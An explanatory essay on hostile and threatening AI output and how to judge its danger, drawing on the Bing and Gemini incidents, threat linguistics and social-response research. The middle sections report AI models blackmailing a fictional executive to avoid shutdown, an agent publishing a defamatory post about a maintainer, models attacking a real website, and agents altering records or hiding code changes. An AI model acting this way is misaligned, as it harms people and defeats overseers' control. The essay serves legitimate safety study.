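# Why machine-generated threats feel real, and what that means for harm assessment

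## What a machine-generated threat is, and two well-known cases

A machine-generated threat is a message in which an AI system, usually a chatbot, announces or implies that it will harm someone, most often the person reading it. Newspapers and users apply the term more loosely, to almost any machine-generated text that frightens its reader. Much of that text falls under hostile output, a broader category that covers any AI output that insults, demeans or menaces the reader, or wishes them harm. Two incidents made the subject widely known. In February 2023, an early version of the chatbot in Microsoft's Bing search engine sent menacing messages to several of its testers, and in November 2024, Google's chatbot Gemini produced a message telling a student to die. The messages upset even some recipients who understood well how such programs work.

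A chatbot is a program that holds a conversation, usually in writing. Gemini and the Bing chatbot both run on large language models, which are programs that calculate which word, or piece of a word, is likely to come next in a text. The model picks a likely one, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation until the reply is complete. It learns to do this from a huge amount of human writing, much of it from the internet. WHYY's *Microsoft’s new AI chatbot has been saying some ‘crazy and unhinged things’* (2023) compares the process to autocomplete in email. Developers then train the model further by rewarding polite answers and penalising bad ones, which TIME's *The New AI-Powered Bing Is Threatening Users* likens to training a dog. In a chatbot, the text that the model continues consists of the user's messages, the replies so far and usually some hidden instructions from the company.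 The model produces the word "I" in a reply the same way it produces every other word.

### Gemini, November 2024

Vidhay Reddy, a 29-year-old graduate student in Michigan, was using Gemini for homework about the difficulties ageing adults face, including how to prevent elder abuse. According to VICE, his last prompt was a true-or-false question about how many American grandparents head households with children in them. Gemini's reply had nothing to do with the question. It began, "This is for you, human. You and only you." It then told Reddy that he was not special, important or needed, called him a burden on society and "a stain on the universe", and ended with "Please die. Please."

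Reddy was sitting next to his sister, Sumedha, at the time. In CBS News' *Google AI chatbot responds with a threatening message*, he said that the message "seemed very direct" and had scared him for more than a day. Sumedha wanted to throw all her devices out of the window and had not felt panic like that in a long time. In CBS News' *Michigan college student who was told to "please die" by Google AI*, Reddy also described a racing heart, trouble sleeping in the following days, and what he called "a sort of post-traumatic stress", though this was not a diagnosis.

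Some people on Reddit suspected that a user had manipulated Gemini into giving the reply. Reddy denied doing anything to provoke it. Google called the reply "non-sensical" and a breach of its policies, but did not answer when CBS News asked whether such manipulation was possible. The saved conversation is public, and it supports Reddy's account because VICE found no lead-up to the reply in it.

### Bing, February 2023

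The Bing messages came out of very different conversations, several of them with people who were deliberately probing the system. Marvin von Hagen, a 23-year-old student from Germany, got the chatbot to reveal its hidden instructions and its internal code name, Sydney, and posted them on Twitter. Five days later he asked it what it knew about him. In the reply quoted by TIME, the chatbot listed his personal details correctly and called him "a potential threat to my integrity and confidentiality".

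In *Bing*, a post on his weblog, the developer Willison (2023) reprints a separate exchange in full. Von Hagen had asked the chatbot whether it was more important to protect its rules from him or to avoid harming him, so the idea of harm came from the user. The chatbot replied that its rules were more important, but added, "I will not harm you unless you harm me first". It then asked him not to hack it again "or I will report you to the authorities", thanked him and added a smiling emoji. *Bing Unbound*, a roundup of the chatbot's odd behaviour, quotes the most explicit message, which told him that if he provoked the chatbot, "I can even expose your personal information and reputation to the public". Fox Business' *Microsoft AI chatbot threatens to expose personal info* picked up the story from posts by Toby Ord, a research fellow at Oxford.

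Seth Lazar, a philosophy professor, received a list that began "I can blackmail you, I can threaten you, I can hack you". The list then disappeared from the screen, but he had recorded it. The AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of AI failures, preserves the tweet in which he called the episode a threat.

Other testers encountered different kinds of hostility or strangeness. The chatbot's replies to Matt O'Brien, a technology reporter at the Associated Press, called him ugly, short and overweight and compared him to Hitler, Pol Pot and Stalin. O'Brien knew that the program could not think or feel, but told NPR (in a story carried by WHYY) that a person could understand the basics of how it works and still be "deeply unsettled". Roose (2023), *A Conversation With Bing’s Chatbot Left Me Deeply Unsettled*, describes a two-hour conversation in which the chatbot professed love for Roose and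 urged him to leave his happy marriage. Roose had tested half a dozen advanced chatbots and knew that they predict the next words in a sequence, but he still had trouble sleeping afterwards.

Yusuf Mehdi, a Microsoft vice-president, told NPR that these were a handful of examples from a preview that had by then reached a million testers. Microsoft nevertheless capped chats at 5 exchanges per session and 50 per day, a limit it announced in *The new Bing & Edge*.

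### The parts of a threat

Linguists have worked out what makes a message a threat, partly because courts need to know. Fraser (1998), in *Threatening Revisited*, concluded that a threat conveys an intention to do something the addressee will dislike and an intention to intimidate. Christensen (2019), in *Indirect threats as an illegal speech act*, developed this into a list of conditions, using messages from Danish court cases. The speaker must refer to a future act. The hearer must believe the speaker can bring it about, and the speaker must believe the hearer does not want it. The speaker must also want the hearer to think the act will happen, whether or not the speaker plans to do it, and the utterance must count as an attempt to intimidate. A promise differs because the hearer wants the act, and a warning differs because the speaker neither controls the harm nor wants it.

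A threat has a speaker, a target, a harm that the speaker announces, an implied intention and ability to carry it out, and sometimes a condition. People often leave some of these unsaid. Three-quarters of the 68 written threats in Christensen's sample were indirect. One amounted to "2 hours left", which was frightening only because a stalker sent it after a series of texts about "getting" the victim. This dependence on context led Storey (1995), in *The language of threats*, to doubt that anyone could define a threat without it. Schiller similarly argues in *Is that a threat?* that no English sentence is a threat by default.

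Schiller and Christensen disagree about whether a threat needs a condition. Schiller treats a threat as an attempt to change someone's decision, so it always has a condition, even if nobody states it. On this view, a torturer who tells a victim what is about to happen is announcing a plan, not making a threat. Christensen rejects this view, citing a collection of 470 American threats in which only about a quarter had a condition. A letter reading "We will kill all of you" gives its victims nothing to comply with. Christensen's view is more useful for hostile text from machines, which can menace a reader without demanding anything. A threat, then, is a message stating or implying that its speaker will harm someone, with or without a condition.

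The messages fit this definition to very different degrees.

| Part | Gemini to Reddy | Bing to von Hagen, on hacking | Bing to von Hagen, on exposure | Bing to Lazar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target | "you, human" | von Hagen | von Hagen | Lazar |
| Harm by the speaker | none | a report to the authorities | release of personal information | blackmail, hacking |
| Condition | none | another hacking attempt | provocation | none stated |
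| Intention | no act announced | "I will" | implied | implied |
| Ability | not mentioned | implied | "I can" | "I can" |

All three Bing messages are threats. The one to Lazar mentions only what Bing can do, not what it plans to do, but Christensen describes references to the speaker's abilities as a standard indirect form of threat. The Supreme Court wording that Schiller quotes concerns unlawful violence, so none of the three would obviously count as a "true threat" in American law.

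The Gemini message is harder to classify. It has a very specific target and is crueller than anything in the table's other columns, but it doesn't mention any act by the speaker. "Please die" is a request. In the philosopher John Searle's classification, which Christensen uses, a request is an attempt to get the hearer to do something, while threats belong with promises and vows, which commit the speaker. Indirect threats, however, routinely leave the reader to infer the harm, and a sender who wants someone dead might be expected to act. Many readers evidently took the message in some such way. CBS called it threatening, TechRadar ran the headline *Did Google's Gemini AI spontaneously threaten a user?*, and Reddy compared the episode to one person threatening another. But Christensen's indirect threats all include something from which to infer the harm, such as a time, a place or a boast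 about the sender's skills, and Gemini's message did not. Strictly, it was hostile output rather than a threat, though that does not make it any milder.

### Four questions that the word "threat" runs together

Calling all of these messages threats blurs four questions whose answers can differ within a single case:

- What do the words mean?
- Does the system intend anything by them?
- Could it act on them?
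- What does the recipient perceive?

The definition above concerns meaning, but Fraser's account also includes an intention to intimidate. If a chatbot has no intentions, then on that account Bing never threatened anybody. *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language* (2026) argues that the way chatbots are built gives strong reasons to deny them communicative intentions, though it still treats their output as meaningful. A communicative intention, in the philosopher Paul Grice's sense, is an intention to change what a listener thinks or does, partly by getting the listener to recognise that intention. According to *Pragmatics beyond humans* (2025), much of the general discussion likewise concerns why language models cannot genuinely perform speech acts, which are things done with words, such as promising or apologising. Williams and Bayne (2024), in *Chatting with Bots*, point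 out that chatbots at least appear to assert, ask, warn and pretend, and that people naturally describe their output in those terms.

An assessor can classify a message without settling whether an intention exists, because classification depends on what the message implies about its speaker. "I will report you" implies an intention either way. Legal writers have made a similar point about people. Christensen quotes Lawrence Solan and Peter Tiersma's view that a threatener "need only appear sincere". The parallel is imperfect, since Solan and Tiersma still require a speaker who wants to be believed.

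Capacity to act is what the system could do to carry out a threat, given its tools, access and permissions. Police have long assessed this separately from what a person says. *Threat Assessment* (Fein, Vossekuil and Holden, 1995) distinguishes between making a threat and posing one: many people who make threats never pose one, and some who pose a serious threat never state it. A review from the Combating Terrorism Center at West Point cites a 1998 analysis of assassinations and attempts, in which fewer than a tenth of 83 attackers and near-attackers had communicated a direct threat. Those figures describe people and give no rate for machines, but the distinction still applies, because a chatbot can produce a lurid threat it has no means of carrying out, and a system with wide access could do damage without producing any hostile text.

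Bing had little ability to carry out its threats. According to the instructions von Hagen extracted, the chatbot's action was "limited to the chat box". It could search the web, which is how it found his affiliations and Twitter follower count, and this probably made its talk of exposing him more believable. But it had no evident way to publish anything. Roose likewise noted that the chatbot could talk about destructive acts but not commit them.

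Recipients' perceptions did not follow from any of this. Perceived intent is the recipient's impression that the source of a message means to hurt them, whether or not it does. Von Hagen received the plainest threats but told TIME that he did not feel personally at risk because the tool's capabilities were limited, though he did fear for the long term. Reddy received no threat in the strict sense and was frightened for more than a day. Roose lost sleep over declarations of love. These few people chose to talk to reporters, and their situations differed in more than the wording of the messages. Von Hagen went looking for odd behaviour, whereas Reddy was doing homework, so surprise may account for much of the difference. Still, the cases show that fear does not always rise and fall with how explicit a threat is or with the machine's power to carry it out.

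### The assessor's problem

Anyone who grades such messages, whether a tester before release or a company handling complaints, must decide what the grade measures. If it measures how closely the words fit the definition of a threat, Bing's messages to von Hagen rank above Gemini's message to Reddy. If it measures the fear recipients reported, the order reverses. If it measures capacity to act, both rank near the bottom, which seems wrong for Gemini, because a machine's own powers are only part of the danger. Reddy worried about a reader who was alone and already considering self-harm. The request itself could endanger that reader, even if Gemini had no tools.

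Fear has a drawback as a measure because people differ and almost any sentence may alarm somebody. Danish criminal law offers a possible way around this. Christensen explains that under the penal code a threat must be fit to provoke serious fear, but a court does not have to find that the victim felt it. An assessor who borrowed that test would no longer depend on one person's reaction, but would need to know what kinds of message from a machine are fit to frighten people, and which people. Without that knowledge, it remains open whether the assessor should score the words, the danger or the fear.

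## Why language models produce hostile text, and when they could act on it

To judge how dangerous a hostile message is, an assessor has to know why the system produced it and what the system could do next. Chatbots can produce hostile text without malfunctioning, because of the ordinary way developers build them.

### From human writing to a hostile reply

Language models are trained on human writing, which contains many insults and threats. It includes forum feuds, crime novels about blackmailers, and science fiction about machines that turn on their makers. When a model that predicts text well is given the first half of a quarrel, it has to assign a high probability to the kind of thing an angry person would write next.

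Developers then train the model to avoid such replies. In *Can ChatGPT reciprocate impoliteness?*, the linguists Tantucci and Culpeper (2026) describe how OpenAI does this for ChatGPT. People rank replies, a second model learns to predict their rankings, and OpenAI trains ChatGPT to favour replies that the second model scores highly. Separate moderation software checks for messages that are violent, hateful, sexual or about self-harm.

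This training makes hostile replies unlikely without erasing what the model has learned about hostility. A useful chatbot needs that knowledge to recognise threats and write a villain's lines. Further training can bring hostility back by accident. Andrew Lensen, a computer scientist in Wellington, explained one such result in the Science Media Centre's *"Bad behaviour" begets "bad behaviour" in AI*. Researchers trained finished models on many examples of computer code with security holes, and the models began to give violent or malicious answers to questions unrelated to code.

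The last step in producing hostile text happens in the conversation, where everything written so far affects which words are likely to come next. After twenty lines of abuse, more abuse is the continuation that most resembles human writing. Safety training makes that continuation less likely, and the reply depends on which influence is stronger at that point.

This explanation fits Bing, whose testers had brought up rules, secrets and harm before it produced threats, but not Gemini's message to Reddy, which followed ordinary homework questions. Models choose among likely words with some randomness, so a service with millions of users should occasionally produce a very improbable reply. This may explain the message Reddy received, but that is only a guess.

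### Five parking disputes

Tantucci and Culpeper used five real arguments over parking spaces to measure how the conversation affects a model's responses. The arguments came from YouTube clips that people at the scene had filmed and uploaders had labelled "rude" or "nasty". After each turn in the transcripts, the researchers gave ChatGPT 4.0 the setting and the conversation so far, and asked it for "the most plausible response" by a named speaker. They then asked it to explain its choice.

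They scored every turn, human or generated, with one formula. A conventional pattern of insult or threat added two points, each impolite word added one, and using "you" to aim the remark at someone added one more. They then adjusted the score for the length of the turn. Before that adjustment, "idiot" scores 3 and "you fucking idiot" scores 5. The researchers also drew each dispute as a network, with a dot for each turn, larger dots for ruder turns, and an arrow linking each reply to the turn it answers. This produced five networks of what people had said and five of ChatGPT's replies to the same turns.

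In a Bayesian regression, which gives a range of probable values for each effect, people were ruder than ChatGPT. Their turns averaged about 1.6 points and ChatGPT's about 1.0, a gap of 0.53 (95% range 0.08 to 0.97), largely because people swore more. But ChatGPT's replies became ruder as the disputes went on, by 0.08 of a point per turn (95% range 0.01 to 0.14). At that rate, ChatGPT would take twelve or thirteen turns to add one point, the value of a single swear word. The range comes close to zero, so the true rise could be very slight.

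Some individual lines are vivid, which the averages don't show. In the third dispute, a man films and confronts a couple who have parked in a family space with no children with them. As the argument heated up, ChatGPT wrote "Say that again you speccy little gobshite" for the driver and "You do that and I swear I'll key your fucking car." for the man filming. In form, the man's reply is a complete threat, with a speaker, a target, a harm and a condition.

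About 27% of ChatGPT's turns contained an implied insult, usually sarcasm, compared with 9% of the human turns. When the driver threatened to smash the other man's glasses into his face, the real man swore at him, while ChatGPT had him say, "Wow. Threatening people over parking — real tough guy, aren't you?" Replies to implied insults tended to be milder in both sets of disputes. But ChatGPT's sarcasm was not always gentler than what the real person said. One woman joined the real argument with "Excuse me" and "Could you move please?", whereas ChatGPT had her tell the man to get a grip.

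The scoring formula gives no points for sarcasm, which limits how much can be concluded from ChatGPT's lower average. Tantucci and Culpeper warn that implied insults are not necessarily milder, and cite a small earlier study in which people judged unconventional insults more harshly. The measured rise may reflect the latest human remark as much as the build-up of the whole conversation, because ChatGPT was always answering real human remarks, and people in such disputes also tend to get ruder as they go. The published analysis of the rise does not separate these two effects.

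The study does not show ChatGPT turning on an ordinary user. The researchers had asked it to supply a plausible line for one stranger to say to another, and a polite line would often have been a wrong answer. ChatGPT therefore had no opponent of its own, although Desmarais (2026), in *ChatGPT mirrors abusive language in heated conversations, study finds*, reports the researchers' view that it was in effect "striking back" at one. Its explanations read like a linguist's notes, describing what speaker C was doing to speaker A, and some of its replies included a request to confirm that the material was for an academic project. A 2025 experiment by Quan and Chen, which Tantucci and Culpeper cite, came closer to the situation of a rude user. ChatGPT 4.0 responded to impolite prompts with less engagement than usual, not with insults.

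The result still shows that a chatbot with safety training will write threats when they fit the surrounding text. A user may supply such text unintentionally by arguing with the chatbot or drawing it into a dark story. How easily this happens will vary between systems. OpenAI told Desmarais that the study had used GPT-4o, which is no longer available, and that the company had since made its models more reliable in long conversations.

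### Whether a model can mean what it writes

Murray Shanahan and colleagues gave a well-known sceptical answer in *Role play with large language models* (2023), which compares a chatbot to an actor improvising a part. Training gives the chatbot a default part, the helpful assistant, but the model has also learned from many other characters, and it continues in the manner of whichever ones fit the conversation so far. If a user treats the chatbot as a sinister machine, it may play that character and say it wants to survive, even if nobody behind the part wants to survive. In the parking study, the model was explicitly asked to play a role. Nobody had asked Bing to do so, but the testers' questions about its secret name and rules may have had a similar effect.

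This account helps less once the character can act. An actor playing a poisoner doesn't poison anyone, but a model playing a blackmailer can send the threat if it has an email account. Shanahan and colleagues accept that a role-played character could do real harm, so their account describes what the model is, not how dangerous it is. If a model plays the same part whenever certain circumstances arise, it is hard to say how attributing a "real" intention to it would improve predictions of its behaviour.

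Other researchers define intention by the pattern of a system's choices, regardless of what, if anything, lies behind them. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (Francis Rhys Ward and colleagues, 2024) gives one such definition. Roughly, a system intends an outcome if it would have acted differently had that outcome been guaranteed anyway. Someone who sets an alarm to wake at six would not set it if a friend had promised to wake them. Likewise, if a model sends a threat to prevent its own shutdown, it should not send one when the shutdown has already been cancelled.

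This definition is too easy to satisfy. A thermostat turns on the heating to warm a room, and would leave it off if the room were going to be warm anyway, yet nobody thinks a thermostat intends anything. A defender of the definition can answer that language models choose among far more actions, for far more varied ends. But this reply makes intention a matter of degree, and leaves open how much intention a threat requires.

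### Blackmail in a simulated office

In 2025 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, ran a comparison close to the one that Ward and colleagues' definition calls for. *Agentic misalignment* describes its tests of 16 models from several developers. Each model worked as an agent, an AI system that can take actions with software tools as well as write replies. The model was called Alex and oversaw a fictional company's email. It could read every message and send its own without anyone's approval. The emails revealed that an executive, Kyle Johnson, planned to shut Alex down that afternoon and was having an affair.

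Many of the models tried to blackmail the executive. In one message, Claude Opus 4 told him that his wife and superiors would receive evidence of the affair if he went ahead, and added, "Cancel the 5pm wipe, and this information remains confidential." Bing had made a similar threat to von Hagen, but Alex also had an email account and a list of addresses.

Anthropic ran each version of the test 100 times per model. In one version, the model faced replacement and had a goal, promoting American interests, that clashed with the company's new direction. In another, it faced replacement by a system with the same goals.

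| Model | Blackmail, replacement and goal conflict | Blackmail, replacement only |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 96% | 86% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 96% | 73% |
| GPT-4.1 | 80% | 0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 79% | 66% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 65% | 1% |
| GPT-4o | 15% | 0% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0% | 0% |

Anthropic's researchers repeatedly rewrote the scenario to make harmful behaviour by two Claude models more likely, so these figures don't estimate how often an office agent would blackmail somebody. They closed off the alternatives by implying that colleagues had already failed to change Johnson's mind, that the rest of the board couldn't be reached, and that his likely successors agreed with him. They also put the affair and the shutdown close together among the emails, which may have prompted the models to use every detail, much as readers expect every detail in a story to matter. Anthropic knew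 of no such case in real use at the time.

In the control runs, where the emails made clear that nobody would replace the model and there was no clash of goals, none of the 16 models attempted blackmail. By Ward and colleagues' standard for intention, this is evidence that the models sent threats in the other runs to bring something about. The models' written reasoning also supports this, since several described the affair as leverage and some called using it unethical before going ahead. Anthropic cautions that such reasoning may not reflect the process that produced the action.

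The role-play account can explain the controls equally well. An AI character that faces no threat has no reason to blackmail anyone, so a model that was only continuing a story would also change its behaviour when the threat disappeared. Anthropic tried to find out whether Claude Opus 4 took the scenario seriously, but the results were inconclusive. When researchers told the model to consider first whether it was in a test, it attempted blackmail in 55.1% of the runs where it stated that the situation was real, and in 6.5% of those where it stated that it was in a test. The model may hold back when it detects a test, or a story may work better when its narrator treats it as true.

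The runs without a threat are just as important for assessing capacity to act. In one, Claude Sonnet 3.6 wrote directly to Johnson's wife, posing as an automated security system. In another, Gemini 2.5 Flash announced the affair to all employees. Both messages would have harmed Johnson without any prior threat, so a filter that checked only for threats addressed to him would have missed them.

### What later training changed

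When Anthropic's researchers added instructions that included a ban on using personal affairs as leverage, Claude Opus 4's blackmail rate fell from 96% to 37%. Further training worked better. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) attribute the problem to the safety training for the Claude 4 models, which had consisted almost entirely of ordinary chats without tools. They argue that when the model was given office emails, it treated the prompt as the opening of a dramatic story and fell back on what it had learned from human writing about how an AI behaves in one.

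In a test where Claude Sonnet 4 could sabotage research, the model misbehaved more often when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude, which suggests that its safety training may have been partly tied to the Claude character. Gulf News' *Claude blackmail threats linked to 'evil AI' narratives online, Anthropic says* quotes the company as saying it believes the threats originally came from internet text that portrays AI as evil and bent on its own survival.

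The remedies that Kutasov and colleagues tried also fit this explanation. They first trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples of an AI declining to misbehave in situations much like the tests. Its average rate of misbehaviour fell only from 22% to 15% over three tests that included blackmail. When the examples also explained the values behind the refusal, the rate dropped to about 3%. A much smaller set of conversations, in which the AI advised a human user on an ethical dilemma, worked equally well. In a separate experiment, the researchers cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19% using documents about Claude's constitution (Anthropic's statement of how the model should behave) and stories about AIs that behave admirably, even though the stories were not specifically about blackmail.

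Tantucci and Culpeper argue that there is no clear way to resolve the conflict between imitating people and behaving well. The Claude results involve a different model and a different kind of misbehaviour, but they suggest that training can at least make models behave much better. A good score on one test does not prove general improvement, however. Claude Sonnet 4.5's blackmail rate fell to near zero after training on scenarios similar to the tests, but in unfamiliar situations it still misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had no such training. In a 2026 follow-up, Anthropic described newer failures in simulated workplaces, including agents that altered records, hid a code change or mislabelled a transcript, none of which requires writing anything that would frighten a reader.

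### The attack on Scott Shambaugh

In February 2026, an AI agent outside the laboratory published an attack on a real person, Scott Shambaugh. He is a volunteer maintainer of matplotlib, a free software library for drawing charts, and reviews changes that other people propose to it. The agent, which used the name MJ Rathbun, ran on OpenClaw, free software that lets people run AI agents on their own computers with little supervision. It had submitted a change to matplotlib, but Shambaugh rejected the change because the project requires a human who understands the code to take part in each contribution.

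In *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, Shambaugh recounts that the agent responded with a public blog post with his name in the title. In it, the agent used his past contributions to accuse him of hypocrisy, attributed his decision to insecurity and prejudice, and presented invented details as fact. A second post listed lessons from the episode, including "Fight back". The agent later published an apology and kept proposing changes to other projects.

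Nobody has established how much of this a human directed. The agent's operator came forward anonymously and denied having ordered the attack or read it before it appeared. The operator said their usual instruction when people commented on the agent's work was "you respond, dont ask me". They also shared the file that defined the agent's personality. It described the agent as a "scientific programming God" and included instructions not to "stand down" and not to be an asshole, but no instruction to harm anyone. The operator's story can't be verified, and they had reason to play down their part. Shambaugh estimates a 75% chance that the agent acted without direction, a 20% chance that the operator directed or approved the attack, and a 5% chance that a human was posing as an AI. Part of the evidence for autonomy is a continuous 59-hour run of activity that included the code, the attack and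 the apology.

Strictly, the post was not a threat, because it announced no future act. It harmed Shambaugh's reputation in much the same way that Bing's message had threatened to harm von Hagen's. The difference was that the agent had a blog, an account on the code-sharing site GitHub and permission to use both unsupervised. The post also persuaded some readers. Shambaugh estimates that about a quarter of the comments he saw sided with the agent, mostly where someone had linked to its blog rather than to his own account of events.

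Shambaugh calls the argument that such agents are only playing characters "true but irrelevant". He compares the situation to a burglary, in which it makes no difference to the householder whether the intruder is a career criminal or is trying out the lifestyle. He is right about the damage, but intention still matters for prevention, because an operator who orders attacks calls for a different response from a badly written personality file.

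### What agents can reach now

Agents from large developers have also acted on real systems by mistake. In September 2026, The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* described security tests in which Anthropic had told Claude that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a faulty set-up had connected it to the open internet. Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository of Python software, and Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company's website in four separate runs. The models were running without the security safeguards included in released products.

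The Next Web points out that no model had decided to break out. All four incidents took place in evaluations built by the same outside partner, and Anthropic says it notified everyone affected. The same actions would have harmed nobody inside a sealed simulation.

The capacity of language models to act on threats has changed since Bing's threats in 2023. An agent with a browser can fill in forms, upload files and write to strangers, and it may be able to do so even when its developers believe that it cannot. This capacity depends on the agent's permissions and on whether a person must approve each action, so an assessor cannot infer it from the model's name or the wording of a message.

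### Four cases

A threat may seem intended or not, and separately, the machine may or may not be able to act on it, which gives four combinations. "Seems intended" here means that the person affected has that impression, whether or not the machine intends anything.

| | The system could act | The system could not act |
|---|---|---|
| Seems intended | The blackmail email to the fictional executive; the attack on Shambaugh | Bing's threat to expose von Hagen; Gemini's message to Reddy |
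| Does not seem intended | Claude's attack on a real website during what it had been told was a simulation | ChatGPT's line about keying a car, written at a researcher's request |

The top row contains frightening messages, and the left column contains systems that could do damage with their own tools. A developer who looks only for hostile text will miss the bottom left cell, where a system could do damage without sending a frightening message. Looking only at access would lead a developer to dismiss cases in the top right cell, like that of Reddy, who was afraid for more than a day.

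A case can also move between cells even if the words stay the same. The line about the car would seem intended to a user who received it during a real argument with a chatbot. A threat to publish someone's secrets moves to the left-hand column once the operator gives the system an email account, a change the recipient usually can't see. Von Hagen had read Bing's hidden instructions, but most people who receive a threat from a machine can judge it only by the message.

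## The experiments on social responses to computers

People who see only a message may react as if a person had sent it. Researchers began testing this in the early 1990s, using computers that did little more than display text. In 1994 Clifford Nass and two colleagues at Stanford University published *Computers are social actors*, which included an experiment on whether people are polite to computers. The title, shortened to CASA, became the name of a research programme. Its central claim is that people apply social rules to computers automatically, even when they know that computers have no feelings. If this is right, it would help explain why Roose and O'Brien were unsettled by text they knew a machine had generated.

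### The politeness experiment

Most people give a kinder answer to a colleague who asks "How am I doing?" than to a third party who asks about that colleague. The Stanford team wanted to know whether the same thing happens when a computer asks. *The Media Equation* (Reeves and Nass, 1996), the book that brought the programme's results together, describes the procedure in detail. So does *The CASA theory no longer applies to desktop computers* (Heyselaar, 2023), which reports a repeat of the experiment.

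Each participant sat alone at a desktop computer that showed plain text and buttons, with no pictures or voice. The computer acted as a tutor. The experimenters said it would choose its material to suit what the participant already knew, but everyone saw the same 20 facts in the same order. The facts were about American life, such as the percentage of teenagers who kiss on the first date, and after each one the computer asked how much the participant knew about the subject.

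The computer then gave a test of 12 multiple-choice questions, including one on what percentage of Americans marry their high-school prom date. The questions had no objectively correct answers, but participants didn't know that, and the computer told all of them that they had got the same eight right. While reviewing the answers, it praised its own teaching with remarks such as "this computer performed extremely well". The praise made it obvious what a polite evaluation would be. The researchers otherwise kept the machine as impersonal as they could, so it never called itself "I", used the participant's name or mentioned emotions.

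Finally, participants rated the session on about twenty adjectives, including "competent", "friendly" and "helpful". Some used the computer that had just taught them, and others used an identical computer elsewhere. The average rating was 5.6 on the same computer and 4.5 on the different one, with about ten people in each condition. Ratings also varied less on the same computer. The researchers had predicted this too, because polite answers are more alike than honest ones.

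When Reeves and Nass explained their prediction afterwards, every participant said confidently that they would never change an evaluation to be polite to a computer. Nobody had guessed that the experiment was about politeness. All of the participants used computers daily, and many wrote their own programs.

The researchers found the same pattern when a paper questionnaire replaced the second computer, and again when the computers spoke with recorded human voices. The voices made people no more polite than text had.

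### From politeness to a general claim

*The Media Equation* sets out this procedure step by step. The researcher finds a published experiment about how people treat one another, replaces "person" with "computer" and runs it again. Reeves and Nass count 35 studies of this general kind, some about pictures and television, and conclude that "media equal real life". They say this holds for everyone, including experts, and that thinking about it does not make it go away.

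One of the Stanford experiments concerned reciprocity, the habit of returning favours. According to The Dish's *Following Our Programming* (2013), participants first searched for information on a computer that gave either useful or poor results. They could then help the computer match a colour palette to human perception. People whose computer had been useful spent much more time on this task.

Other experiments tested stereotypes and personality. Participants rated a computer with a female voice as more expert on love and relationships, and one with a male voice as more knowledgeable about computers. For *Can Computer Personalities Be Human Personalities?* (1995), Nass, Moon and colleagues used a few simple cues to create "dominant" and "submissive" computers, then tested them on 48 people. Participants preferred the computer whose personality resembled their own, just as people tend to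 prefer others who are like them.

The teammates experiment shows most clearly what such results can and can't establish. In *Can computers be teammates?*, Nass, Fogg and Moon (1996) asked 56 students to rank 12 objects by their usefulness for surviving in a desert. Each student discussed the objects with a computer that had its own ranking, after which the student could revise their list. The computer's ranking rearranged the student's in a fixed way, so every student faced the same amount of disagreement. The researchers told some students that they were on the "blue team" with the "blue computer", while others worked as individuals. Separately, they told some students that they would receive the same evaluation as the computer, and others that only their own work would count.

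The team name had no effect on anything the researchers measured, but the shared evaluation had a large effect. Students who expected it felt more like part of a team, found the computer's information better and friendlier, and moved their rankings closer to the computer's.

Nass and colleagues conclude that having a computer as a teammate has the same effects as having a human one. But no student in the experiment had a human teammate. They compared their results with earlier studies of people, so the experiment shows that the reactions had the same direction, not that they were equally strong. Part of the result could also have a less social explanation, because a student who shares a mark with a computer has a practical reason to take its advice seriously.

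Aharoni and Fridlund (2006) compared how people behaved with an interviewer they took to be either a human or a computer. Participants tried harder to please and engage the supposed human, and the researchers concluded that the computer "did not merit equivalent social status". A social response to a machine can therefore be real but weaker than the response to a person.

Almost all the machines in the Stanford experiments were helpful or flattering, and experiments with unpleasant ones mostly came later. But *The Media Equation* contains one anecdote about apparent hostility. In a well-known interface project, a software bug made an on-screen character vanish suddenly, which disturbed users because they felt that the character had got angry and left.

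### The mindlessness account and its rivals

Reeves and Nass attribute their results to evolution. For nearly all of the 200,000 years that humans have existed, anything that behaved socially was a person. The brain therefore developed quick social reactions and no automatic way to exempt machines. People can override these reactions, as when they remind themselves that a frightening film is only a film, but this takes effort, and they tend to fail when they are tired or busy.

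Nass and Moon gave a somewhat different explanation in *Machines and Mindlessness* (2000), which emphasises habit. Through long practice, people learn social scripts, which are standard sequences of behaviour for familiar situations, such as ordering a drink in a bar. A machine can set off one of these scripts, especially if it uses ordinary language, responds to what the user said earlier and does a job that people usually do. The user then follows the script without attending to the signs that nobody is there. Nass and Moon call this "mindlessness", by which they mean that the user has not stopped to ask whether the script fits, not that the user is stupid.

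If social responses to computers are an evolved reaction, they should not fade within thirty years, but if they are a habit, people can unlearn it or replace it with another.

Both explanations are alternatives to the simpler idea that people believe the computer has a mind. Nass and Moon used "anthropomorphism" only for a sincere belief of this kind, which is narrower than its usual meaning, and argued that it could not account for the results. Their participants were experienced users who agreed that computers don't have feelings and denied having been polite to one. Their answers rule out a considered belief. They are weaker evidence against a fleeting impression that a person would reject on reflection, which may be enough to frighten somebody.

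The other rival explanation is that people respond to the programmer. On this view, being polite to a computer makes sense because a person wrote its words. Reeves and Nass asked participants whether they had thought about the programmer while giving their ratings, and none said yes. Since people may not notice their own motives, the researchers also pointed out that participants who used two computers assumed the same person had programmed both. If they had been sparing that person's feelings, they should have been just as polite on the second machine.

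Sundar and Nass (2000) tested the question more directly in *Source orientation in human-computer interaction*. All participants had the same interaction with a computer, but some were told they were dealing with the computer itself and others with its programmers. If people always have the programmer in mind, both groups should react the same way. The work became a standard reference for the view that people can treat a computer as the source of its messages, not just as a channel for someone else's.

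Paul Dourish, then at Apple Research Laboratories, reviewed *The Media Equation* and accepted its data but not its conclusion. He pointed out that a reader who crumples an annoying newspaper and throws it away is not treating it as a social actor. He also thought the book underestimated its participants. In one of its experiments, people preferred news on a television labelled as a news set to the same news on a set labelled "news and entertainment". Reeves and Nass attributed this to people's trust in experts, but Dourish suspected it reflected what Americans know about how broadcasters produce news.

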